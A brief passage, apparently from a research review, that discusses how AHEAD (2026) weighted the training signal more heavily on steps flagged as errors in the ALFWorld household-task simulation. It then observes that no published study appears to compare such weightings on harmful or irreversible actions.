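*AHEAD* (2026) comes closer to weighting individual mistakes. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, its training signal was larger on steps that a language model identified as errors than on routine ones. This shows that a weighting can single out errors, but not that it gives more weight to the more harmful ones. No published study appears to compare these weightings on harmful or irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file.
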